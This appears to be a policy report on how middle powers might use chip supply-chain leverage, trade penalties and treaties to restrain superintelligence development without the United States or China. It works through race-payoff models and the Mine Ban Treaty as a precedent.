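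Eichner and Pethig (2015) examined an embargo in a model with two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in how much damage they suffer. Depending on these differences, the embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. In some cases the embargo would have held a global agreement together, but the members would not have carried it out. In some of these cases, payments among the members could get them to do so. An AI coalition might likewise need to compensate the members that lose most from its own sanctions, such as a country whose largest company makes chip equipment.

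### Who depends on whom in AI

Middle powers control some parts of the chip supply chain that the leading states cannot easily replace. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, describes the chain as extremely narrow. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. TSMC makes its AI processors in only a couple of plants. Two South Korean companies and an American company dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processors.

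| What a government could withhold | Who controls most of it | Who would suffer, and how soon |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography machines | Netherlands | makers of advanced chips, over years |
| Chip fabrication | Taiwan | American chip designers, within months |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | AI chip companies, within months |
| The European market | European Union | American and Chinese exporters, quickly |
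| The best models, and cloud computing | United States | users in most other countries, within hours |
| Chip designs | United States | anyone building data centers, within months |
| Security guarantees | United States | Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, in any crisis |
| Refined minerals | China | chip and electronics makers, within months |

The timings are rough, but the difference between hours and years matters greatly in a confrontation. In June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

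If middle powers stopped sending chips to the United States, the effect would build up slowly, because American data centers would keep the chips they already have. If American computing power would otherwise double every year and the cutoff stopped all growth, the United States would still have about as much as on the first day, but this would be half of what it would otherwise have had after one year and a quarter after two. A company in a middle power that depends on an American model could lose access to it on the day the cutoff began.

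American law also applies to some of the assets that middle powers control. Brookings notes that American export rules cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. Middle powers can also rely on American suppliers even as they try to become more independent. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing AI models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

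The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists China first among the countries where mining and refining of raw materials for chips are concentrated. Chinese companies also publish strong AI models that anyone can download. These give middle powers an alternative to American models, but customs officers could not keep the Chinese models out, since a user needs to download one only once.

### A treaty among middle powers

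The most ambitious proposal for an agreement without the leading states is the middle-power treaty to prevent superintelligence, which would take effect once its members had 20% of world GDP and population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of AI services from them. They would also set red lines for dangerous AI research, each with a penalty. As a state crossed more of them, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right to use force in self-defense.

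All members would apply each penalty together, which would make their response predictable and spread any retaliation among them. The designers expect membership to become more attractive as the coalition grows and trade with non-members shrinks, as happened under the Montreal Protocol. Eventually, each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining first, and the last one outside would be isolated from nearly everyone.

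The export controls are the strongest part of this plan, but they need the countries that supply the technology to be members. Taiwan and South Korea make most of the relevant chips and memory, but both rely on the United States for their defense, so joining an embargo against it would be a huge risk. The Netherlands is freer to act. If ASML stopped deliveries, new chip plants would take longer to build, and if it also stopped servicing its machines, that would disrupt existing plants. Dutch governments have restricted ASML's exports before, but under American pressure and to keep advanced machines from China.

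The import limits would be harder to sustain than those in the Montreal Protocol. Members of the Protocol could make their own chemicals, but a middle power that shut out American AI services would leave its companies with weaker tools than their foreign competitors have. Those companies would probably press their government to drop the limits.

A coalition centered on the European Union could withstand a trade dispute better than one whose members trade less with each other. EU countries send roughly 60% of their goods exports to each other, so most of their trade would continue during a dispute. Canada sent about three quarters of its goods exports to the United States in 2024. In the ten-state example, Canada would be a member whose largest trading partner is the outsider, and it would lose more by joining a trade ban than its partners could make up.

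The designers acknowledge that their plan depends on timing. If American or Chinese leaders believe that superintelligence is close and would give them a decisive advantage, they may accept enormous economic losses to get it. Nordhaus's club had a milder form of this problem at $100 a ton. A trade penalty can outweigh the cost of testing models or reporting incidents, but it may never outweigh what a government expects to gain from winning the race to superintelligence.

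#### Pressure on one member at a time

One critic objects that the plan relies on members sharing the burden of retaliation, while the United States can threaten or reward them separately. It could offer one government access to its best models and threaten another with tariffs or the loss of military support.

The ten-state example suggests that an outsider could break up a coalition of nine with offers to only two members, worth a little over 6.5 in total. With nine members and an ordinary outsider, each member gains 4 by staying, so an offer worth slightly more than 4 is enough to make one leave. The coalition is then smaller, so the next member gains only 2.5 by staying. After a second departure, the remaining members gain nothing by staying, and after a third they would rather leave.

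The plan's designers agree that this is a good point and say their first version did not address it. They suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect. They also reply that the coalition would need governments deeply convinced of the danger. Washington could buy off a government with weaker motives, but it would struggle to tempt one that expects superintelligence to end its independence even if all goes well.

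Heavy penalties would help only if the remaining members could do more harm than the United States could. In the example, a member that leaves already loses all its trade with the others, but this does not stop the breakup.

Conviction is a better answer, but a government that fears superintelligence might still accept an American offer if it thought the rest of the coalition would continue without it. It would refuse only if it believed that its departure could bring the treaty down. The Netherlands, with its control over lithography, would have more reason to believe this than a member whose contribution others could replace.

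### Chip controls with the leading states inside

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by four members of MIRI's governance team, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous AI development while keeping current, safe uses available. The treaty relies on a coalition led by the United States and China, so the outsiders in this plan are other countries.

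In the agreement MIRI describes, members would gather their advanced chips into registered data centers, where inspectors could check how the chips were being used. They would deny non-members new chips and chipmaking equipment, and stop them from renting members' chips for forbidden work. They would also ban AI services from non-members. A project clearly moving toward superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or disabling of its hardware.

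Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing power for beneficial uses. Richer members would give poorer ones technical assistance and help with costs. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's combination of a trade ban and a fund. The offer would be valuable to the many countries that have few advanced chips of their own.

A coalition of China, the United States and their close allies would contain the main chip designers, the leading developers and most of the world's computing power, so almost every other state would depend on it. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out, and MIRI says that no country outside the coalition could realistically make state-of-the-art AI chips. Outsiders could still look for algorithms that need fewer chips, but MIRI expects that finding them would take a country with little computing power many years.

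If the United States joined and China did not, the coalition would keep much of this leverage. American companies design most AI chips, and American allies supply the essential machines and memory. China has its own chip industry, so the controls would slow it down but not stop it. If China joined and the United States stayed out, the coalition would have much less to withhold, apart from minerals. To withhold more, it would need Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to side with China against the United States, which protects them.

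MIRI also wants to make it dangerous for a state to join and then leave. A departing member would have twelve months to help neutralize its large chip clusters and other assets useful for building superintelligence. It would still face enforcement afterwards if it joined the race to superintelligence. In the coalition model, a state leaves with everything it had before, so this rule would make leaving much less attractive than the model assumes. The rule could also discourage the United States, which has the most chips to lose, from joining.

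### Closing markets to countries without certification

A certification scheme requires less of outsiders than a treaty that halts AI development. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed one in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organization would set standards for overseeing AI and certify countries whose regulation met them. Members would refuse imports from uncertified countries if the goods were made using AI, and could also stop exporting AI chips to those countries.

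The organization would certify a country's system of oversight, not individual models. This avoids a technical problem that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) raises in its review of treaty proposals. Britain's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that tests could not yet provide confident assurance that a model was safe. An inspector can more easily check whether a country requires tests, protects whistleblowers and has a regulator with the power to stop a project.

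The import rule has the same weakness as the one the Montreal parties abandoned. Customs officers cannot tell whether an engineer used AI to design a car part. Programmers now use AI so widely that a strict rule would also shut out most American software. Members could probably apply the rule only to AI services and a few products that obviously contain AI.

Aviation offers a working precedent. American regulators check whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards. If a country fails, its airlines cannot start new routes to the United States. The rule works because foreign airlines badly want to fly there. Certification for AI would put similar pressure on a small country outside the agreement, but members would find it much harder to close their markets to the United States, which supplies most of their advanced AI.

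Europe could still get considerable cooperation from companies by certifying them individually. OpenAI or Google might accept independent tests to keep European customers, even if the American government stayed outside the agreement. If a company earned $10 billion a year in profit from member countries and the tests cost it $1 billion, it would have a strong reason to comply.

Trager's design would remove this option, since careful and reckless companies in an uncertified country would both lose access to the market. But if companies were certified instead, a developer could sell a certified model in Europe while using a more dangerous one only inside its American offices, where European inspectors have no authority.

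### Bargaining for a share instead

Forethought, a research group that studies how societies should prepare for very advanced AI, proposes that middle powers instead use their leverage to secure continued access to the best AI, on the same commercial terms as American companies. In an essay, it argues that the United States needs allies to stay ahead of China, so middle powers should help it and demand this access in return.

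They could strengthen their position by hosting data centers, investing in AI companies and becoming important customers. They would also need a credible alternative, which Forethought thinks can only be China. If Washington refused them access, they should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought acknowledges that this is far outside what governments currently consider acceptable.

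Allies who have access today might lose it once the United States had superintelligence and no longer needed them. The essay therefore suggests a way for allies to destroy American data centers if Washington broke its promise. It also suggests that middle powers demand that superintelligence be built to refuse any order to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. They would have to secure this guarantee while they still had leverage, and by the essay's own account it would be very hard to verify.

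This strategy fits the balance of dependence better than an embargo, because middle powers would be asking the United States to keep selling something its companies want to sell. But the strategy does little to reduce the danger of losing control of AI. Middle powers would be helping the United States race, and their threat to supply China could speed up China's development. A government also cannot easily promise chips in exchange for access while threatening to withhold them unless development stops. Forethought proposes that middle powers ask for a slowdown if the United States seems close to total dominance, but says Washington might refuse.

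Brookings is more cautious, recommending that middle powers pool money, data and public purchasing so that they have alternatives in areas such as robotics, hospitals and power grids. It advises them not to use lithography or memory chips as threats, since this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. On this view, both sides should hold back because each could hurt the other.

### The American-led supply-chain group

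These proposals have not been implemented, but the United States has been organizing many of the same countries around the same supply chain through an initiative called Pax Silica. It began in December 2025 with seven signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The EU joined in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

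On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which reproduces much of the State Department's announcement. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The signatories agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and on stronger enforcement of national rules that protect them. They also proposed five working groups, including one on security and one on "pro-innovation" policy.

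The declaration aims to protect AI supply chains from theft, disruption and hostile control, but it does not limit what anyone may build. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the declaration never names China, although it refers to economic coercion and unauthorized technology transfers. Chinese state media clearly took China to be the target, and Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle".

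Japan, South Korea and India have now promised to protect AI supply chains together with the United States. This is a serious problem for a safety coalition without the United States, because the promise would make it awkward for these countries to cut those supply chains off. Japan and South Korea are essential suppliers, and India is the country that could most easily help a middle-power treaty meet its population threshold. The Netherlands did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, but it belongs to the EU, which has joined the wider initiative.

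The United States has also used the initiative to spread its view of regulation. At a summit in June 2026, 35 economies signed a statement on AI opportunity, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. According to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said that governments should not approach AI mainly through restriction.

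Washington may go further and ask members to stay out of other groups. Brookings describes a draft letter, reported by Reuters in August, in which the State Department tells the 35 signatories that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organization with 29 founding members, which Kazakhstan had joined while also signing Pax Silica. The wording could also cover a safety treaty among middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

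For now, Pax Silica binds its members fairly loosely. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports criticism that it is non-binding and unfocused. The State Department said in March that it intended to provide $250 million for a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. Japan and the United Kingdom are also on the Dutch government's list of supporters of the Paris Call. They evidently see no conflict between the two initiatives, although the Paris Call has not yet asked them to withhold anything from the United States.

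## When an outsider can pull ahead: AI race models and the cost of restraint

A government that expects to win a race to superintelligence may accept almost any trade penalty to stay outside an agreement. Its absence can also hurt members in two ways that the coalition model leaves out. First, a single outside project could cause the disaster that members made sacrifices to prevent, which limits how much danger the agreement can remove. Second, members may fall behind a rival that ignores the rules, so they give up more by belonging, and some countries give up much more than others.

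### How national efforts combine

Economists sort shared problems by how countries' efforts combine. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* explains three basic cases using climate change, smallpox and an asteroid.

Efforts to slow climate change add up because only total emissions matter. Eradicating smallpox depended on the country that did least. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the disease would still exist if nobody had isolated the patient and vaccinated the people around them. Deflecting an asteroid would take only one successful effort, and a single country would have enough reason to do it alone.

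Suppose nine countries each make an effort of 10 and a tenth makes none.

| How efforts combine | Result | Share of the best possible result |
|---|---|---|
| They add up | 90 | 90% |
| The weakest decides | 0 | 0% |
| The best decides | 10 | 100% |

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) applies these categories to work on AI safety. Common safety standards need many contributors, partly because developers may otherwise move to places with lighter rules. Every country needs basic monitoring, since unsafe development in one can endanger all the others. A research breakthrough, such as a reliable way to prove that a system will behave as intended, could come from one country and protect everyone.

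The dangers can be sorted in the same way. For most accidents, the total harm is the sum of the harm done in each country. A Canadian hospital that tests its diagnostic software will harm fewer patients even if American hospitals don't test theirs. An agreement to prevent such accidents therefore benefits its members whether or not the leading states join.

Misuse depends on how a company releases its model. If the model runs only on the company's own servers, the company can block dangerous users, and each company that does so prevents some harm. But once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, it cannot take the model back. If nine developers withhold a model that could help someone make a biological weapon and a tenth publishes an equally capable one, terrorists can use the published model. Everyone's protection then depends on the least careful developer, although one country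 could still reduce the harm by developing a vaccine.

Loss of control of a superintelligence is the clearest case in which the outcome depends on the weakest effort. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty states that if anyone, anywhere builds a superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. Because any one capable state could build superintelligence, preventing it requires restraint from all of them. A country with few chips and no leading developers is not a weak link, even if its government is careless.

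Even here, the members' restraint may help a little if disaster is uncertain. Suppose ten careful projects each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe and one reckless project carries a 20% chance, all independently. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 28%. If the ten careful projects stop, it falls to 20%. If the reckless project instead becomes as careful as the others, it falls to about 10%, even with all eleven continuing.

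One outsider can therefore undo everyone else's restraint when the risk comes from openly released models or superintelligence, but not when it comes from ordinary accidents. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) notes that when the lowest effort decides the result, each player does best by matching that effort. A state then has no reason to free ride if everyone else holds back, but it loses its reason to hold back if one capable state refuses. During the campaign against smallpox, other countries could help a government that lacked the means to vaccinate. Similar help cannot bring in an American or Chinese government that can restrain its developers but does not want to.

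### Why falling behind matters more to some states

Matching the lowest effort would be harmless if every state wanted all the others to hold back and had nothing to gain by going ahead alone. But AI may give a state power over its rivals. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents this with a simple formula:

security = own capability − *ψ* × rival's capability

The number *ψ* measures how much a rival's strength worries a state. Suppose *ψ* is 1, two rivals both have a capability of 10, and a year of racing adds 4. Each state's security is 0 now and will still be 0 next year if both race or both pause. If only one pauses, its security falls to −4 and its rival's rises to 4. Both therefore race, although a joint pause would leave them just as secure and avoid the danger.

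A middle power, by contrast, loses little by pausing. Suppose its capability is 1 and a year of effort would add 0.1, while a leading state outside the treaty races from 10 to 14. The middle power's security falls from −9 to −12.9 if it races too, and to −13 if it pauses, so pausing lowers its security by only 0.1. Nearly all the harm comes from the outsider's progress and happens whether or not the middle power joins the treaty.

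### The race payoff model

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of their series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, compare racing with an agreement more fully. These guarantees are devices on AI chips that would let a state prove how it uses them. The game has two rival powers, and an agreement between them is worth 1 to each. If either breaks it, both race. The agreement is stable if

*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1

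*W* is the value of winning the race, *d* is the chance that the race ends in disaster for both sides, and *p* is the chance that the state that breaks the agreement first wins. The left side is that state's expected payoff from racing, counting both losing and disaster as 0.

Aarne and Petrie's example sets the value of winning the race, *W*, at 1.5 times the value of the agreement, and the chance of disaster, *d*, at 10%. Racing is then worth 1.35 × *p*, where *p* is the chance of winning, so the agreement is stable as long as *p* is below 74%. If the chance of disaster were above a third, even a state certain to win would prefer the agreement.

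#### A leader with an 80% chance of winning

The same calculation applies to a state deciding whether to join. Aarne and Petrie write that joining could still make sense for a leader with an 80% chance of winning the race, but at the values in their own example, racing would be worth 1.35 × 0.8 = 1.08 to that leader, slightly more than the agreement. The leader would join only if the chance of disaster were above about 17%, or if winning were worth less than about 1.39.

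The rival could also offer concessions. With the remaining 20% chance, it expects only 0.27 from racing, so it could give up a little over 0.08 of the agreement's value and still be far better off. On these numbers, a leading state's refusal need not be final, but the weaker side may have to accept unequal terms.

A payoff of zero for losing is hard to defend. Aarne and Petrie themselves consider it unrealistic, since a state would probably rather lose to human rivals than have AI destroy it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which also models two rivals, lets a state that loses without a disaster keep part of its payoff. A state that expects to keep more after losing will accept a higher risk of disaster before it prefers an agreement. If the loser keeps 0.3, racing is worth 1.13 to the 80% leader, and it prefers the agreement only if the chance of disaster is above 21%.

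#### When the race continues anyway

The 1 on the right side of the original inequality is the value of an agreement that ends the race. A treaty without the United States and China would not end it, so the inequality doesn't show that a middle power should join, even though the left side is only 1.35 × 0.01, or about 0.01, for a middle power with a 1% chance of winning. The middle power should instead compare holding back with competing while the leading states race.

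Suppose again that winning is worth 1.5, losing safely is worth 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 10% in either case. A state that holds back while others race has no chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The table compares this with each state's expected payoff from competing.

| State | Chance of winning if it races | Value of racing | Value of holding back alone | Cost of restraint |
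|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 1.13 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| China | 20% | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Middle power | 1% | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

The middle power loses about 0.01 by showing restraint. Early warnings of incidents or access to other members' test results could easily be worth more than that, so it has good reason to stay in the treaty. But the chance of disaster is still 10%. A coalition of such states could keep all its members for decades without making a superintelligence any less likely.

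China's decision depends much more on the United States. If both joined, China would get 1 instead of the 0.49 it expects from racing. If China held back while the United States raced, it would get 0.27, a loss about twenty times the middle power's. Even if China's restraint removed all risk of disaster, it would get only 0.3, still less than from racing. Under these assumptions, China has no reason to limit its own frontier development if the United States stays out, although it might still join an agreement on incident reporting.

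The table probably exaggerates the cost of a short pause, because a state that stops for a few months does not lose its whole chance of winning. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state that races while its rival pauses improves its odds by a factor that depends on how much speed it gains. If that factor is 1.65, pausing alone lowers the American chance of winning from 80% to 71%, the Chinese chance from 20% to 13% and the middle power's from 1% to 0.6%. The costs of restraint are then about 0.10, 0.07 and 0.004. The middle power still gives up far less than either leading state, but the gap between the United States and China shrinks to about 0.03.

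#### How much of this is guesswork

Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 for *W* as a compromise. They estimate that *W* would be between 2 and 10 if states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size, and close to 1 if states mainly wanted to keep what they have. If *W* were 2 and the chance of disaster were 10%, the agreement would be stable only if *p* were below 56%.

The 10% chance of disaster is slightly better supported. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raise this figure because an uncontrolled race should be more dangerous than the average future, and because a war between great powers would also count as a disaster. The value of 0.3 for losing, China's 20%, the middle power's 1% and the factor of 1.65 are illustrative and not based on data.

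Models of this kind also usually leave out smaller states. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) follows the standard approach of treating the race as a contest between two identical players, though it acknowledges that companies and smaller states may be involved too. Two-player models cannot show how a coalition of twenty middle powers would behave.

It is safer to assume that middle powers have little chance of winning. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes their chances in a race to superintelligence as slim and finds that they are largely unable, on their own, to make a superpower stop. It also considers a strategy it calls the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies with one superpower and hopes its ally wins. The superpower would have to win, keep control of its AI and avoid a devastating war, and even then the middle power would have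 no protection if its ally turned on it.

A government that makes this bet may lose more by joining a safety treaty than the table suggests. If joining annoyed Washington enough to lower the value of an American victory from 0.3 to 0.28, the middle power would lose 0.018, which is more than its entire loss from restraint.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports the critic Leicht's view that domestic regulation in middle powers never did much to constrain frontier development and is now counterproductive. The payoff model supports the first claim but not the second, since nothing in the model makes the danger worse when a middle power holds back.

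### How outsiders weaken the members

In these models, an outsider affects members only by winning the race or causing a disaster. MIRI's governance team lists several ways countries outside a treaty to halt superintelligence could gradually weaken it long before either happens.

Only a fairly small number of researchers can advance frontier AI, so an outsider could gain a lot by persuading a few of them to move, and the members would lose their expertise. A company could also keep its headquarters in a member state and do its forbidden research abroad. Other members would then wonder whether the company's home government knew, and that suspicion could damage the treaty even if the government was innocent.

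Companies outside the treaty can charge less because they do not pay for safety tests and inspections. This gives companies in member states, or in states considering joining, a reason to lobby against the treaty. MIRI expects reluctance about the treaty to spread, since even responsible companies will worry about competing with rivals that accept more risk. The payoff table leaves out the cost to domestic companies, which can matter even to a middle power with almost no chance of building superintelligence, because its AI industry may employ thousands of people.

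Members also have to monitor the outsiders, which costs each member most when the coalition is small. Suppose 50 countries have enough chips to need monitoring, and monitoring each outsider costs 1 unit a year. Ten members would have to monitor 40 countries, so each member would pay 4 units a year. Forty members would have to monitor only ten, so each would pay 0.25 units, a sixteenth as much. MIRI thinks small countries will hesitate most, because they have smaller economies and less developed intelligence services.

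Finally, outsiders can find algorithms that do more with less computing power. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over two years. To keep blocking equally capable models, the members would have to keep lowering their limit, and the ban would cover more and more ordinary research.

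MIRI's proposed treaty would forbid citizens and companies of member states to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who moved abroad to do it would risk arrest. Members would pay former AI developers to work on safer projects, which would also make it more expensive for an outsider to hire them. A technical body could tighten the limits immediately if outsiders made progress, and the change would last 30 days unless the treaty's council objected.

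MIRI designed these measures for a coalition that includes the United States and China, and they look much weaker if either country is the outsider. France, for example, could not realistically threaten to arrest every French researcher who takes a job in San Francisco, or inspect American laboratories. Subsidies large enough to compete with American salaries would be very expensive. Only measures that members can apply at home, such as protecting whistleblowers and auditing their own companies, would still work.

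### How long rivals could trust a pause

Even if both leading states joined an agreement, each would worry that the other was secretly continuing AI development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. In the model, both take part only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

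In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if the other fails to respond in time. If the other finds out in time, it starts racing again, and the cheater gets only 1.0. Let *m* be the average number of discoveries per month that monitoring would produce while a secret program was running, and *w* the number of months before a discovery would come too late. Cheating does not pay if

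*m* ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) / *w* = 0.383 / *w*

Here, successful cheating adds 2.2 to the payoff from racing, and cooperation adds 1.5. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, so neither will agree to an *m* above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can be met only if *w* is at least 6.9 months.

At the start of the pause, a follower that cheats needs 12 months to catch the leader, leaving enough time to respond. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and a secret program that starts later can use more of them. Catching up would take 8.6 months if the program started after one year, and 5.7 months after two. The catch-up time drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause, and from then on deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the countries are willing to accept.

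| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never possible |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | never possible |

Gan took the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the monitoring cost and the values of survival and power without evidence, so the figures in months are not forecasts. The shrinking response time is a more robust result, because it appears in every variation Gan tried where there is any time to respond at first.

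The game does not include a third country, but the effect of adding one is easy to estimate. The two rivals would worry about it most while both were pausing, because it would have little chance of catching them if they raced. Suppose this worry lowered the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.2 and changed nothing else. The necessary response time would rise to 13.6 months, but only 12 are available on the first day, so the pause could never begin. A modest outside threat can therefore prevent an agreement that both leading states would otherwise want.

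#### If one leading state pauses alone

Gan also examines a pause by the leader while the follower keeps racing. The leader stays ahead for 12 months, twice its original lead, because the follower had been getting about 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to copy. Scher and colleagues are less optimistic and expect the nearest Chinese company to catch up about six months into an American pause. They expect someone else to catch up in a couple of years if both countries pause, unless the two can enforce the pause worldwide.

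Whether restraint by the leader alone reduces risk depends on its form. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 29%, almost as low as the 27% for a joint pause of the same length. But if the leader caps the monthly risk from its own development, the global chance of catastrophe rises to 97%. The cap slows the leader most when its AI is already very capable, which gives the less careful follower time to catch up at the most dangerous stage.

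These percentages rest on a pessimistic scenario and on the assumption that the first country to reach the most advanced AI ends the danger from both, perhaps by stopping the other's program. Without that assumption, even a joint 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79% instead of 7%. Still, the monthly cap suggests that when only one leading state joins an agreement, a rule that makes its own projects safer could make the world less safe if it slows that state at the wrong moment.

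### How quickly a member should be able to leave

A leading state may be more willing to join an agreement if it knows it can leave before an outsider overtakes it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) works out how much notice a state should have to give before leaving. The paper assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit the computing power used to train a model, and that the countries outside the agreement are much weaker but not powerless.

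In Finke's scenario, an outsider that is far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data center for them. The fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data center is 12 months, but one developer has already completed a frontier facility in about four. Finke therefore recommends a withdrawal notice period of four months, so that members could leave the treaty and stay ahead before the outsider finished building. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, only about 28% had shorter notice periods.

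Under MIRI's plan, a departing state spends twelve months helping to neutralize its chips. An outsider with a four-month construction time could therefore use what it built for eight months before the member was free of the agreement. But the long process also protects the other members. With only four months' notice, they would have little time to persuade the departing state to stay or to prepare for a race against it. Finke worries mainly about an outsider catching up, and MIRI about a member that leaves with a huge stock of chips.

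The construction times are real data, but the rest of Finke's case depends on the assumptions that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's build-up, that construction will not get faster, that the United States leads China by about seven months, and that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If members could track chips well enough to see a build-up coming, they could accept a longer notice period.

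A member might also try to leave without using the withdrawal clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, under strict conditions, and Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members could qualify. But the parties must not have foreseen the change, and that would be very difficult to argue if they had signed knowing that the United States or China was outside and racing ahead. An explicit escape clause, like those in some naval treaties between the world wars, would be more dependable.

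Finke's reasoning applies to a treaty whose members are ahead and want to stay there. If China joined such a treaty without the United States, the event meant to justify withdrawal would already have happened on the first day. Middle powers have no lead to protect, so a notice period of a year or more would put them at little disadvantage and would give the other members more time to respond to a departure.

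## Arms treaties that lacked great powers or military rivals

In the race models, a state with a good chance of winning drops its own limits if a rival outside the agreement keeps going, while a state with almost no chance has little to lose by holding back. No AI treaty is old enough to test this, but some arms treaties are. Under those treaties, some outsiders came to follow rules they had never accepted, while some members left because they feared an outsider.

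### A mine ban without Washington, Moscow or Beijing

Anti-personnel mines explode when someone steps on or comes near them, and they stay dangerous for decades after a war. UN talks in the mid-1990s produced only modest limits because every state had to agree, including those that used mines most. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a complete ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts how a coalition of small and middle powers, working with campaign groups, deliberately bypassed the UN process. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty, and it entered into force in March 1999.

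Members of the Mine Ban Treaty may never use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. They cannot attach reservations, which are exceptions a state claims for itself when it joins. The United States wanted an exception for the Korean Peninsula, but the negotiators refused, and it stayed out. Russia and China also stayed out. Keeping strict terms with fewer members is close to the strategy of starting small that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommend.

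The great powers never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but by mid-2025 it had 166 parties, including every EU country and every NATO member except the United States. Of these, 94 had destroyed more than 55 million mines in total, according to *Landmine Monitor 2025* (ICBL-CMC, 2025), the yearly report of the international campaign against mines and cluster munitions. But Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines for destroying stockpiles by 15 years or more, and most of the members that still have land to clear have been working on it for two decades.

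Members of the landmine ban could benefit without the great powers. A mine harms whoever walks over it, so a country that clears its own fields protects its own people even if Russia stays outside the treaty. In the terms used for AI dangers, the efforts are additive, meaning that each country's work reduces the total harm even when others do nothing.

### Did the outsiders change?

More than 50 countries have made anti-personnel mines. ICBL-CMC now lists 12 possible producers, all outside the treaty, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be active. China is on the list because it has never promised to stop. In 1999 the campaign estimated that countries outside the treaty held about 160 million mines. Its more recent estimates are below 50 million, mostly because it now uses a much lower figure for China, which nobody outside China can check.

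The American record is better documented. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, writes that the United States made no new mines, paid more than any other country for mine clearance, and used mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. It also transferred none until late 2024, when President Biden supplied some to Ukraine.

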